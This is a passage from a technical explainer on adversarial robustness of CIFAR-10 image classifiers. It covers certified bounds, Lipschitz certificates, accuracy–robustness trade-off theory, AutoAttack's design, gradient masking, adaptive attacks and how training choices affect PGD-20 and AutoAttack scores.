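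The two bounds also nearly meet for other models of this kind. The table includes three from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), called IBP, TAPS and SABR after their training methods. The last two rows come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). Its method, AD-CERT, trains a network to stay close to IBP's requirements while imitating the outputs of an adversarially trained "teacher" with the same architecture.

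| Network, at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's verifiable model | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% | 0.40 points |
| IBP | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% | 0.1 points |
| TAPS | 49.1% | 34.8% | 34.6% | 0.2 points |
| SABR | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% | 0.4 points |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 points |
| AD-CERT's teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% | about 42 points |

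On the first five networks, the attacks missed at most 0.85 percentage points of vulnerable images. They may not be as precise on adversarially trained networks, because certified training produces networks whose outputs are easy to bound, and these may also be easy to attack.

The teacher's certified accuracy of "about 0%" is a rough estimate. Melis and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per image and stopped after it had failed on the first ten. Judging by the AutoAttack score, perhaps four of those ten could have been certified. A larger test might have certified a few images, but spending 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images would take almost 116 days.

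### Certificates from a limit on sensitivity

Another kind of certificate generalises the linear case, where the sum of absolute weights limits how fast the score can change as the inputs move. Such a limit is called a Lipschitz constant, $L$. If each class score of a network has the constant $L$ with respect to the ℓ∞ distance, an attack of size at most $\varepsilon$ can lower the top score by at most $L\varepsilon$ and raise any other by at most $L\varepsilon$. The attack therefore cannot change the label if the gap between the top two scores exceeds $2L\varepsilon$.

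With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the required gap between the top two scores is 0.063. Scores of 0.90 and 0.80 therefore give a certificate, but 0.90 and 0.85 are too close. An image with the closer scores may still be robust, because the network need not change at its maximum rate when the image is perturbed.

Almost every standard feed-forward network has a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value after ordinary training, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound for the whole network, but the bound is often too loose to be useful. If ten layers can each double a difference, the bound is 1,024, even if the ten layers never all double the same difference. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore build each layer so that its constant is at most about 1. Certifying a prediction's robustness then takes no more computation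 than classifying the image.

This approach has produced the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on the SoK Certified Robustness leaderboard. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) reached 41.78%, with 54.75% clean accuracy, by training a Lipschitz network called SortNet on CIFAR-10 plus 10 million generated images. The leaderboard lists 21.78% for a method from 2018 and 40.39% for the original SortNet of 2022, so most of the progress came before 2023.

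Newer work does not seem to have passed it. The 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues leaves out the version with generated images, and the original SortNet still leads there at 8/255. The best result for a ReLU network in that comparison is AD-CERT's 35.84%, just ahead of De Palma's 35.52%.

### What a certificate costs

Comparing networks with the same architecture gives the fairest measure of the lost accuracy. AD-CERT's accuracy is 19.86 percentage points below its teacher's on clean images and 5.30 points below it under AutoAttack. The loss in clean accuracy may be larger, since Melis and colleagues also list an adversarially trained network of this architecture with 78.95% clean accuracy and 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack.

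Part of the explanation is that the two kinds of training optimise different losses. Adversarial training uses the loss at the images its attack finds, which is at most the worst-case loss. Early certified training used the loss implied by the intervals, which is at least the worst-case loss and often far above it. Training on that loss reduces accuracy because it also penalises combinations of unit outputs that no image can produce. However, De Palma reports that training with tighter bounds gave worse results than training with loose IBP intervals, apparently because the loose intervals vary more smoothly as the weights change. Recent methods, including AD-CERT and his own, combine the two kinds of loss and use a verifier for the final proof.

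The loss in accuracy looks even greater in comparison with the strongest adversarially trained models. The top entry on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. SortNet's true robust accuracy on the test set is proven to be at least 41.78%. The RobustBench leader's 73.71% is only an upper bound, and no proof rules out a true value below SortNet's. For that to be the case, the attacks would have to have missed more than 3,000 vulnerable images, which seems unlikely after years of work on them.

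### Must robustness cost clean accuracy?

Certificates can lower accuracy, but adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy even without one. Theorists disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. If it is, part of the gap between a model's clean and robust accuracy comes from the classification task itself, and better training cannot remove it.

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known argument that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) describes the argument's construction, in which each example has one feature that nearly always matches the label and many others that are only weakly related to it.

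Suppose the strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, in 95% of examples and the opposite in the rest. Suppose there are also 3,071 weak features, each a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.036 in one class and −0.036 in the other. One weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.4% of the time, but the average of all of them does so 97.7% of the time. A model trained to maximize clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

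An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.072 can move each weak feature's mean to that of the other class. This cuts the accuracy of the model that averages the weak features from 97.7% to 2.3%. A model that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%, because a shift of 0.072 cannot turn +1 into −1. Even with unlimited training data, a model can exceed 95% on unaltered examples only by sometimes following the weak features over the strong one, and the attacker controls the weak features.

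The argument assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong, since otherwise a model could use it alone and have perfect standard and robust accuracy. It also assumes that the weak features carry extra information that an attacker can alter. Photographs may well contain many faint patterns that help a classifier a little, but it is much less clear that their robust features are insufficient, because people easily recognise most CIFAR-10 images after pixel values change by up to eight levels.

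The TRADES method rests on a related analysis by Zhang and colleagues. They divide robust error into natural error, the share of examples that the model already gets wrong, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

On RobustBench, the TRADES model has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, at the slightly smaller $\varepsilon$ of 0.031. Its natural error is therefore 15.08%, and its boundary error is at least 31.84%. The equation holds for every classifier and dataset, so it does not by itself imply a trade-off, and both errors could in principle be zero.

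Zhang and colleagues show that natural and robust accuracy can conflict, using points on a line from 0 to 1 divided into strips of width $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within $\varepsilon$ of a strip with the other label. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong on half of them, and no attack can increase that error. In this example, changing the weight in TRADES moves the solution from one classifier towards the other.

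This example works only because points with different labels lie within the attacker's reach of one another. Yang and colleagues checked whether this is true of real images by finding, for every CIFAR-10 training image, the nearest training image from another class in ℓ∞ distance. The closest pair was 0.212 apart, or about 54 levels. Test images were at least 0.220 from any training image of another class. Since the attack can change each pixel value by at most 0.031, the balls around images from different classes do not overlap.

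They then proved that if classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to perturbations of size $r$. This classifier measures the distance from an image to each class and picks the nearest. An image of a frog is at distance 0 from the frog class and, if the measured separation holds generally, at least 54 levels from every other class. After an attack of eight levels, it is at most eight levels from the frog class and at least 46 from any other, so the classifier still labels it a frog. The distance functions are Lipschitz, so the classifier's robustness follows from the same reasoning as the certificates above.

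The theorem removes the strongest reason for thinking that a trade-off on CIFAR-10 is inevitable, but it does little to help build a good model. The ideal classifier needs the distance to every possible frog image, and the training set contains only 5,000 of them. A new frog photograph may be closer to a truck in the training set than to any of the frogs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements on a finite dataset do not guarantee perfect results on the full distribution, and that how to train such networks remains an open question.

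The separation is also less impressive than it sounds, because ℓ∞ distance depends only on the colour value that differs most, and two unrelated photographs will nearly always differ by 54 levels somewhere. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, which suggests that closer pairs may exist outside the dataset. If an attack turns a cat into what people see as a dog, the two images are within $\varepsilon$ of each other but belong to different classes, and no classifier can be robustly correct on both.

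Yang and colleagues attribute the observed loss of accuracy to training methods that either do not make networks smooth enough around the data or generalise poorly from training to test images. Croce and colleagues later found a clear relationship between robust accuracy and Lipschitz constants among leaderboard models. This supports the link between smoothness and robustness, but a correlation across trained models cannot show that networks can be made smooth without losing accuracy.

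### The amount of data

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues offered a different explanation, which is that robust classifiers may exist but take far more examples to learn. Their argument uses two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class, and the linear formula from earlier in this section is enough to show the effect.

Suppose each example has 3,072 features. Each feature has a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class, in a pattern the learner must discover, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3.7. The attacker may shift each feature by up to 0.5. A learner who sees one labelled example and uses its features as weights already has about 99.99% clean accuracy, because the errors in the weights mostly cancel when the model sums the weighted features.

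Under attack, the noise in the weights does not cancel. The worst drop in the score is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of absolute weights, and noise makes that sum larger. With one training example, the worst drop is about 4,700, against an average score of 3,072, so robust accuracy is only about 2%. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise, which lowers the worst drop to about 1,930 and raises robust accuracy above 99.9%. The low robust accuracy with one example therefore comes from too little data, not from a trade-off that the task forces.

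Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in a model where each class is noise around one average image, the extra data needed for robustness can grow roughly with the square root of the number of features, whatever the learning algorithm. The result doesn't give an estimate for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 features (a square root of about 55), because it omits constants and real classes are more complicated than those in the model.

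The general prediction fits the evidence better than the exact model does. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also concludes that the amount of training data is very important for robust classification. Altstidl and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of one SortNet configuration from 36.50% to 41.78% by adding 10 million generated images, with little change in clean accuracy. They also found that the gap between a model's training and test accuracy was a good predictor of how much the extra images would help. Because the accuracies are certified, a weak attack cannot explain the gain. However, the generator was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so this is evidence about more varied training examples rather than new photographs.

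## Re-testing published models with stronger attacks

A PGD-20 score is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Anyone with a model's weights can test it again with a stronger attack, without any new training. The new attack searches the same ε-ball around the same test images, and every newly misclassified image lowers the bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested more than 50 models from 35 papers this way and found lower accuracy than the papers had reported in every case but one.

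### Two weaknesses in PGD

Croce and Hein trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss.

PGD uses one step size for the whole search, even when the loss stops rising, so it cannot search broadly with large steps and then refine the result with small ones. In Croce and Hein's runs of 1,000 steps, the loss levelled off after a few steps at almost every step size, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

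The effect of step size depends on the network. Croce and Hein attacked the network released by Mądry and colleagues with 100 steps and five restarts, and accuracy was almost the same with steps of 0.8 levels (44.93%) as with steps of two levels (44.83%). On a network trained with a method called feature scattering, accuracy was 67.38% with steps of 0.8 levels but only 57.31% with steps of 16 levels. A 16-level step pushes every colour value to one edge of its permitted range or the other, so the attack is closer to a guided random search than to gradient ascent. When such a crude search works better than small steps, the gradients are probably misleading.

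The second weakness comes from how networks compute probabilities. A network first gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The probability of class $i$ is then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

Every term in the gradient contains either the probability of a wrong class or the sum of all wrong-class probabilities, $1-p_y$. If the network is extremely confident in the correct label, these probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient.

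Suppose a three-class network gives logits of 4, 2 and 0, with the correct class first. The probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and PGD works normally. Multiplying all logits by 10 preserves their order, so no prediction changes, but the probabilities of the two wrong classes fall to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ and $4 \times 10^{-18}$. Multiplying by 100 instead reduces them to about $10^{-87}$ and $10^{-174}$. The usual number format on graphics processors cannot hold positive values below about $10^{-45}$, so both are stored as zero and the gradient becomes zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still works when the gradient is tiny, but the sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not change the image.

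Croce and Hein attacked a 2019 network, which had 81.30% clean accuracy, with six versions of PGD that used cross-entropy loss. Its accuracy under attack was exactly 78.94% for all six, whatever the step size. Switching only the loss to Carlini–Wagner lowered it to about 40%. Dividing the network's logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy also made PGD far more effective, although it did not change the network's predictions.

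### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's replacement for the fixed step is Auto-PGD, or APGD. The user chooses only the number of steps. With 100 steps at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, it works as follows:

1. Start with a step size of 16 levels, the full width of the ball.
2. At each step, combine three quarters of the usual PGD move with a quarter of the previous move.
3. Keep a copy of the image with the highest loss so far.
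4. Check progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since.
5. After each halving, continue from the saved image.

At the first check, for example, the step size stays at 16 levels only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. If every check halves the step size, the last step is a sixteenth of a level. The attack thus explores the ball first and refines its best result later. On the released networks of Mądry and colleagues and of TRADES, APGD reached a higher average loss than fixed-step PGD at every budget from 25 to 1,000 steps.

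### A loss that ignores scale

To replace cross-entropy, Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give $-(4-2)/(4-0) = -0.5$, and logits of 400, 200 and 0 also give −0.5. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the image correctly and positive when it doesn't. The Carlini–Wagner loss is just the numerator, so it would change from −2 to −200.

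AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to raise one chosen wrong class $t$ above the correct one:

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)/2}.$$

The denominator includes the fourth-highest logit because the original denominator would equal the numerator whenever the correct class ranked first and the target ranked third. The loss would then be −1 however the logits changed, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

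### AutoAttack's four parts

The four attacks run in this order:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy.** One run of 100 steps.
2. **APGD with the targeted DLR loss.** A separate run of 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes.
3. **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong label, treating the boundary between the two classes as flat at each step. It succeeds if that change is no larger than $\varepsilon$. It also takes 100 steps for each of the nine classes.
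4. **Square Attack.** Up to 5,000 random changes to square patches of the image, of which it keeps those that help. It needs the network's output scores but no gradients.

Using several attacks matters because each one fails badly on some networks. On one network trained with an unusual loss, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, while the targeted DLR version left 0.00%. FAB did not lower accuracy at all on a network with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) units, which keep only the largest signals in each layer and set the rest to zero. Square Attack cut that network's accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of the four, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack on a model. APGD with cross-entropy fell as much as 89 points behind.

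### Results of the audit

Croce and Hein tested 49 models that always give the same output for the same image. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of 48 of them, 13 by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30. The exception was a network with a reported accuracy of 52.81%, for which AutoAttack gave 52.84%. The reported figure came from an attack with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 gradient computations per image. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests of defences with random components. All nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

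| CIFAR-10 model, at 8/255 or 0.031 | Clean | Reported under attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Wong and colleagues' fast training | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| Shafahi and colleagues' free training | 86.11% | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
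| k-WTA | 79.28% | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 15.5% | 0.26% |
| Changed training loss, no adversarial training | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |

The 28 CIFAR-10 models at these two values of $\varepsilon$ fall into two groups. Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of eighteen models changed by less than six points from the reported figure, with a median drop of about three. The other ten lost between 11.5 and 40 points. The original tests had missed a few hundred vulnerable images out of 10,000 in the first group and had largely failed in the second. Adversarial interpolation training had the highest reported robust accuracy of the 28, but under AutoAttack it scored well below the much older network of Mądry and colleagues.

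Croce and Hein used released weights where they could, and several authors did not reply or could not supply a model, so these models are not a random sample of published work. The papers had used different attacks, and some had evaluated their models on only part of the test set. The three-point median therefore describes typical published claims of the time and is not a fixed correction for PGD-20.

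### The loss matters more than the step rule, but mostly on a few models

AutoAttack differs from PGD-20 in several ways. To measure the effects of these differences separately, Croce and Hein attacked 43 models across four datasets with every combination of three losses and several step rules, always using 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives the models' average accuracy under the most effective fixed-step attack and under APGD.

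| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered average accuracy by about 4.4 points even with a fixed step size, while APGD's step rule lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the loss. But two models account for nearly two thirds of the 4.42-point difference between cross-entropy and the Carlini–Wagner loss. Their accuracy was 78.94% and 85.72% under cross-entropy, but 40.21% and 0.53% under Carlini–Wagner. Over the other 41 models, the average difference is about 1.6 points, similar to the effect of the step rule, so the choice of loss is mainly a safeguard against rare but very large errors.

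### TRADES and Mądry's network under closer attack

AutoAttack reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 53.08%. The earlier figure of 56.43% had seemed close to final because increasing PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 had barely lowered accuracy. Croce and Hein's separate tests show where the difference between the two figures came from.

| Attack on the TRADES network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 56.61% |
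| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| PGD, 100 steps, five restarts | 55.28% |
| APGD with cross-entropy, five restarts | 55.08% |
| APGD with DLR, five restarts | 54.04% |
| APGD with targeted DLR, nine classes | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |

Going from 20 to 1,000 steps exposed 18 more vulnerable images, and AutoAttack exposed another 335. PGD with 100 steps of almost the same size as in the TRADES paper exposed about 115 of those, so restarts probably account for them. Changing the loss and then targeting each wrong class in turn exposed about 200 more. The targeted attack took 900 steps per image and the untargeted one took 500, but the 1,000-step test suggests that extra steps alone would have exposed few more images.

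The network that Mądry and colleagues released for their contest scored 47.04% under PGD-20 and 44.04% under AutoAttack, a drop of 3.00 points. The 45.8% in their paper is for a different network, so subtracting 44.04% from it understates the drop as 1.76 points.

For this model, most of the drop in accuracy came from a better search with the old loss. APGD with cross-entropy and five restarts left 44.56% accuracy, within about half a point of the AutoAttack result. Unlike on TRADES, the untargeted DLR loss was less effective than cross-entropy, leaving 46.03%, so no single loss is best for every network, even among those trained in fairly ordinary ways.

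### Gradient masking

Most of the largest drops in the audit are cases of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give an attack little or misleading information even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Huge logits can cause it, as in the three-class example. Rounding the input can also cause it by making the gradient zero almost everywhere, as can random operations, which change the gradient from one run to the next. Some defences mask gradients on purpose, while others do it as a side effect that their designers did not notice.

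*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing combined with a software tool, reports that Athalye and colleagues described the problem systematically in 2018 and broke seven defences from a single conference. Later work has identified several warning signs.

High accuracy at a very large $\varepsilon$ is one sign that an attack was too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, gives the example of a defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. At this $\varepsilon$, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey square. The network must then give every image the same label, which is right for only one CIFAR-10 test image in ten. True robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10%, so a stronger attack could have fooled the network on at least about three quarters of the images that survived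 the reported one.

Attacks with no limit on the perturbation provide a similar check. They should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the input with a genuine example of another class. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of a speech-recognition defence because an unlimited attack sometimes failed in its original evaluation.

A third sign is that a gradient-free attack does better than gradient-based ones, which should be stronger because they use more information. Croce and colleagues take this sign from 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues. On the k-WTA network, the gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based attack in AutoAttack reduced it only to 32.34%. Results that vary widely with the loss or step size, as in Croce and Hein's tests, are also suspicious.

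According to Talluri, Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that TRADES, a well-known training method, can also mask gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight between accuracy and stability. They proposed a test of whether the attack has converged, and added random noise during training as a remedy. The released TRADES network lost only 3.35 points in the audit, so it does not seem to be a severe case, but each new model trained with TRADES still needs to be checked.

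### Attacks designed for one defence

AutoAttack runs the same way on every model, whereas an adaptive attack is based on how one defence works and targets its weakest part. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and used adaptive attacks to show that all of them were less robust than claimed. Nearly all of the original papers had already included an adaptive attack, but often one designed for a different defence.

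Ordinary tools were enough in most cases. One CIFAR-10 defence trained several networks to disagree with each other, so that an attack on one would not fool the others. Its published accuracy was 48% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, against an attack with 10 steps of $\varepsilon/10$ each. Those steps add up to $\varepsilon$, only half the width of the allowed perturbation range. When Tramèr and colleagues made the steps three times as large, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 10% when they also used 250 steps, and to 7% when they made three attempts per image. Adding a newer attack, developed after the defence was published, reduced accuracy to zero.

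The k-WTA defence needed a different approach because its output jumps whenever a small change to the image alters which signals are largest. The gradient at one point is therefore a poor guide to how the output changes nearby. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 small perturbations of each image and followed it for 100 steps. Accuracy on an adversarially trained k-WTA network fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left another k-WTA network with 18.50% accuracy.

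Mixup inference was one defence that remained partly robust. It blends each image with random others and averages the network's predictions. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed accuracy of 57%. Tramèr and colleagues lowered this to 43.9% by averaging gradients over many random blends. The same network scored 42.5% without the blending, so almost all of the robustness came from adversarial training.

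Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so breaking all 13 does not mean every published defence fails. For 12 of the 13 papers, the original researchers confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic test can replace adaptive attacks, since for any attack somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They noted that AutoAttack only partly succeeded on two of the four defences both groups tested, and that it cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious images.

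Researchers have since tried to automate the design of adaptive attacks. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues introduced AutoAdvExBench, which tests whether AI agents built on language models can break published defences. Talluri reports success rates of 75% on simplified exercises and 13% on the defences' real code for the best agent, and 54% and 21% for a stronger model. These figures are second-hand, from a review that overstates the results of the AutoAttack audit, and they describe models from 2025 or earlier. The lower success rates on real code still suggest that much of the difficulty lay in working with researchers' code rather than in understanding the attacks.

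### RobustBench's admission rules

Adaptive attacks take too much expert time for a leaderboard with almost 100 entries. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack as its standard test and accepts only models on which that test is likely to work. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

- **The gradients must not be zero in general.** Otherwise an attacker has to fall back on methods without gradients, which are usually less effective, or build a substitute by hand.
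- **The network must be deterministic.** If the label for one image changes between runs, even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and the noise weakens standard attacks.
- **The network must not run an optimisation procedure each time it classifies an image.** Computing gradients through such a procedure is very hard or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules could bias the leaderboard, because a robust defence might break one of them. They considered reliable scores for fewer models more useful than unreliable scores for all. AutoAttack also flags its own result when it may be unreliable, and if anyone finds a better attack, the site lists the lower score in a separate column.

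### AutoAttack can overestimate too

That extra column shows that AutoAttack accuracy is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For most entries, the column matches the AutoAttack score or differs by a few hundredths of a point, perhaps partly because nobody has tried an adaptive attack on them. The difference exceeds 0.3 points for five entries. Three of these add a component to an existing robust network, so they can be compared directly with the original.

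| Added component | Original network, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural-ODE block | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal signals around their average. RobustBench lists the more effective attack on it, which runs the real network forwards but replaces the added component with a smoother function when computing gradients. The neural-ODE block passes the signals through a differential equation. Researchers attacked it with perturbations transferred from the original network, and the fact that these perturbations succeeded is another sign of gradient masking.

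All three components appeared to make the network more robust when tested with AutoAttack, but under the best known attacks, all three networks with the components score lower than the originals. The originals' scores are also upper bounds on robustness, so the comparison does not prove that the components do harm, but the AutoAttack results are no longer evidence that they help.

Other fixed attacks may lower more scores. Talluri also cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It targets losses in which one term's gradient is much larger than the other's.

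### What PGD-20 is still good for

The first argument for PGD-20 is that it needs much less computation than AutoAttack. It takes 20 gradient computations per image. For an image that survives every attack, AutoAttack takes 1,000 APGD steps, 900 FAB steps and up to 5,000 runs of the network for Square Attack. The APGD and FAB steps alone are roughly 100 times as much work as PGD-20.

An attack's speed matters most during training, when researchers need to measure the same network many times. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked robust accuracy while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with existing methods. It fluctuated early on, and later fell on test images while training accuracy kept rising. To see such a curve, or to stop training near its peak, researchers need an attack fast enough to run after every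 pass through the data.

PGD scores can also rank models correctly even if every score is a few points too high. Croce and Hein attacked 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and 16 of them belong to the group with small drops. PGD with 100 two-level steps and five restarts puts 113 of the 120 pairs among those 16 in the same order as AutoAttack, and five of the seven disagreements involve a single model. Over all 25 models, however, only 182 of 300 pairs (61%) agree, compared with 50% expected by chance. PGD is therefore a good guide to the order of models without masked gradients, but selecting the 16 models relied on AutoAttack.

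In a harder test, Gonçalves and colleagues report both scores for eight newer defences that modify an adversarially trained ResNet-18, including their own module, A3.

| Network | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 49.12% | 44.28% | 4.84 points |
| + CAS | 50.02% | 43.40% | 6.62 points |
| + CIFS | 51.30% | 43.65% | 7.65 points |
| + FSR | 51.45% | 45.92% | 5.53 points |
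| + FPCM | 49.92% | 46.14% | 3.78 points |
| + RiFT | 50.79% | 46.21% | 4.58 points |
| + EMFF | 51.04% | 45.84% | 5.20 points |
| + FTA2C | 52.03% | 45.42% | 6.61 points |
| + A3 | 58.66% | 47.28% | 11.38 points |

All eight defences improve on the baseline under PGD-20, but CAS and CIFS fall below it under AutoAttack. A3 comes first under both attacks. Among the other eight networks, 14 of the 28 pairs have the same order under PGD-20 and AutoAttack, which is no better than chance. Most of these networks are within two or three points of each other, so small differences in how well each one resists a particular attack are enough to change their order.

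Stronger attacks can reverse the ranking of even established training methods. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives different treatment to images the network already misclassifies. It beats TRADES under PGD-20 by 0.53 points on ResNet-18 and 0.36 on WideResNet-34-10, but loses to it under AutoAttack by 1.10 and 0.82 points, respectively. Both methods outperform standard adversarial training in all four comparisons.

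The A3 results also show how misleading the size of a PGD-20 gain can be. Gonçalves and colleagues made the module differentiable to avoid gradient masking, and they tested their ResNet-18 with it switched on and off. Switching it on raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.56% to 58.66%, a gain of 7.10 points. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose from 46.72% to 47.28%, a gain of 0.56 points. Most of the robustness the module adds at test time is therefore specific to PGD-20, and an adaptive attack might remove the remaining half point too.

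## How training choices, data and model size change the two numbers

Gonçalves and colleagues could measure the effect of their A3 module at test time by switching it on and off in one trained network. Researchers can't test a new training method this way, because it produces a different network. Instead, they train one network with the new method and others with older methods, try to keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference in accuracy to the method.

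### A typical comparison

Liu and colleagues made a comparison of this kind by training ResNet-18 with their own method, PIAT, and with seven others. Each network trained for 120 epochs, or passes through the training images, on the same schedule. At the end of each epoch, PIAT blends the network's current weights with those from earlier epochs. It also adds a loss term that keeps the network's scores for an image in similar proportions before and after an attack. The training attack took ten steps of $2/255$ at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Liu and colleagues then tested each network against PGD-20 and AutoAttack.

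The other names in the table are variants of adversarial training that differ mainly in the loss or in how they treat individual images and classes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and "best" means the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy.

| Method | Clean, best | PGD-20, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.28% | 50.29% | 46.33% | 41.36% |
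| ALP | 79.74% | 52.37% | 46.13% | 41.88% |
| TRADES | 82.39% | 53.60% | 48.04% | 46.80% |
| MART | 81.91% | 53.70% | 47.45% | 43.65% |
| MAIL | 82.65% | 51.15% | 45.16% | 43.02% |
| CFA | 82.80% | 53.24% | 48.40% | 47.74% |
| RAT | 81.63% | 52.25% | 45.20% | 44.30% |
| PIAT | 80.96% | 53.74% | 48.80% | 47.97% |

PIAT has the highest robust accuracy, but its lead is only 0.04 points (four test images) under PGD-20 and 0.40 points (40 images) under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 1.84 points lower than that of CFA, the runner-up under AutoAttack.

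Equal settings can still suit some methods better than others. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) also trained ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, the method in the first row. With their settings it reached 82.52% clean accuracy and 48.51% under AutoAttack, better than every network in the table except PIAT. Adding label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct label slightly below 1, raised AutoAttack accuracy to 49.24%, above PIAT. PIAT might gain from the same changes, so this does not prove that PIAT has no effect. But its 0.40-point lead over the baselines is weak evidence that it helps, because better settings can raise those baselines by more than two points.

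### Robust overfitting

The last two columns of the table differ because adversarially trained networks usually lose robustness late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs and reduced the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing.

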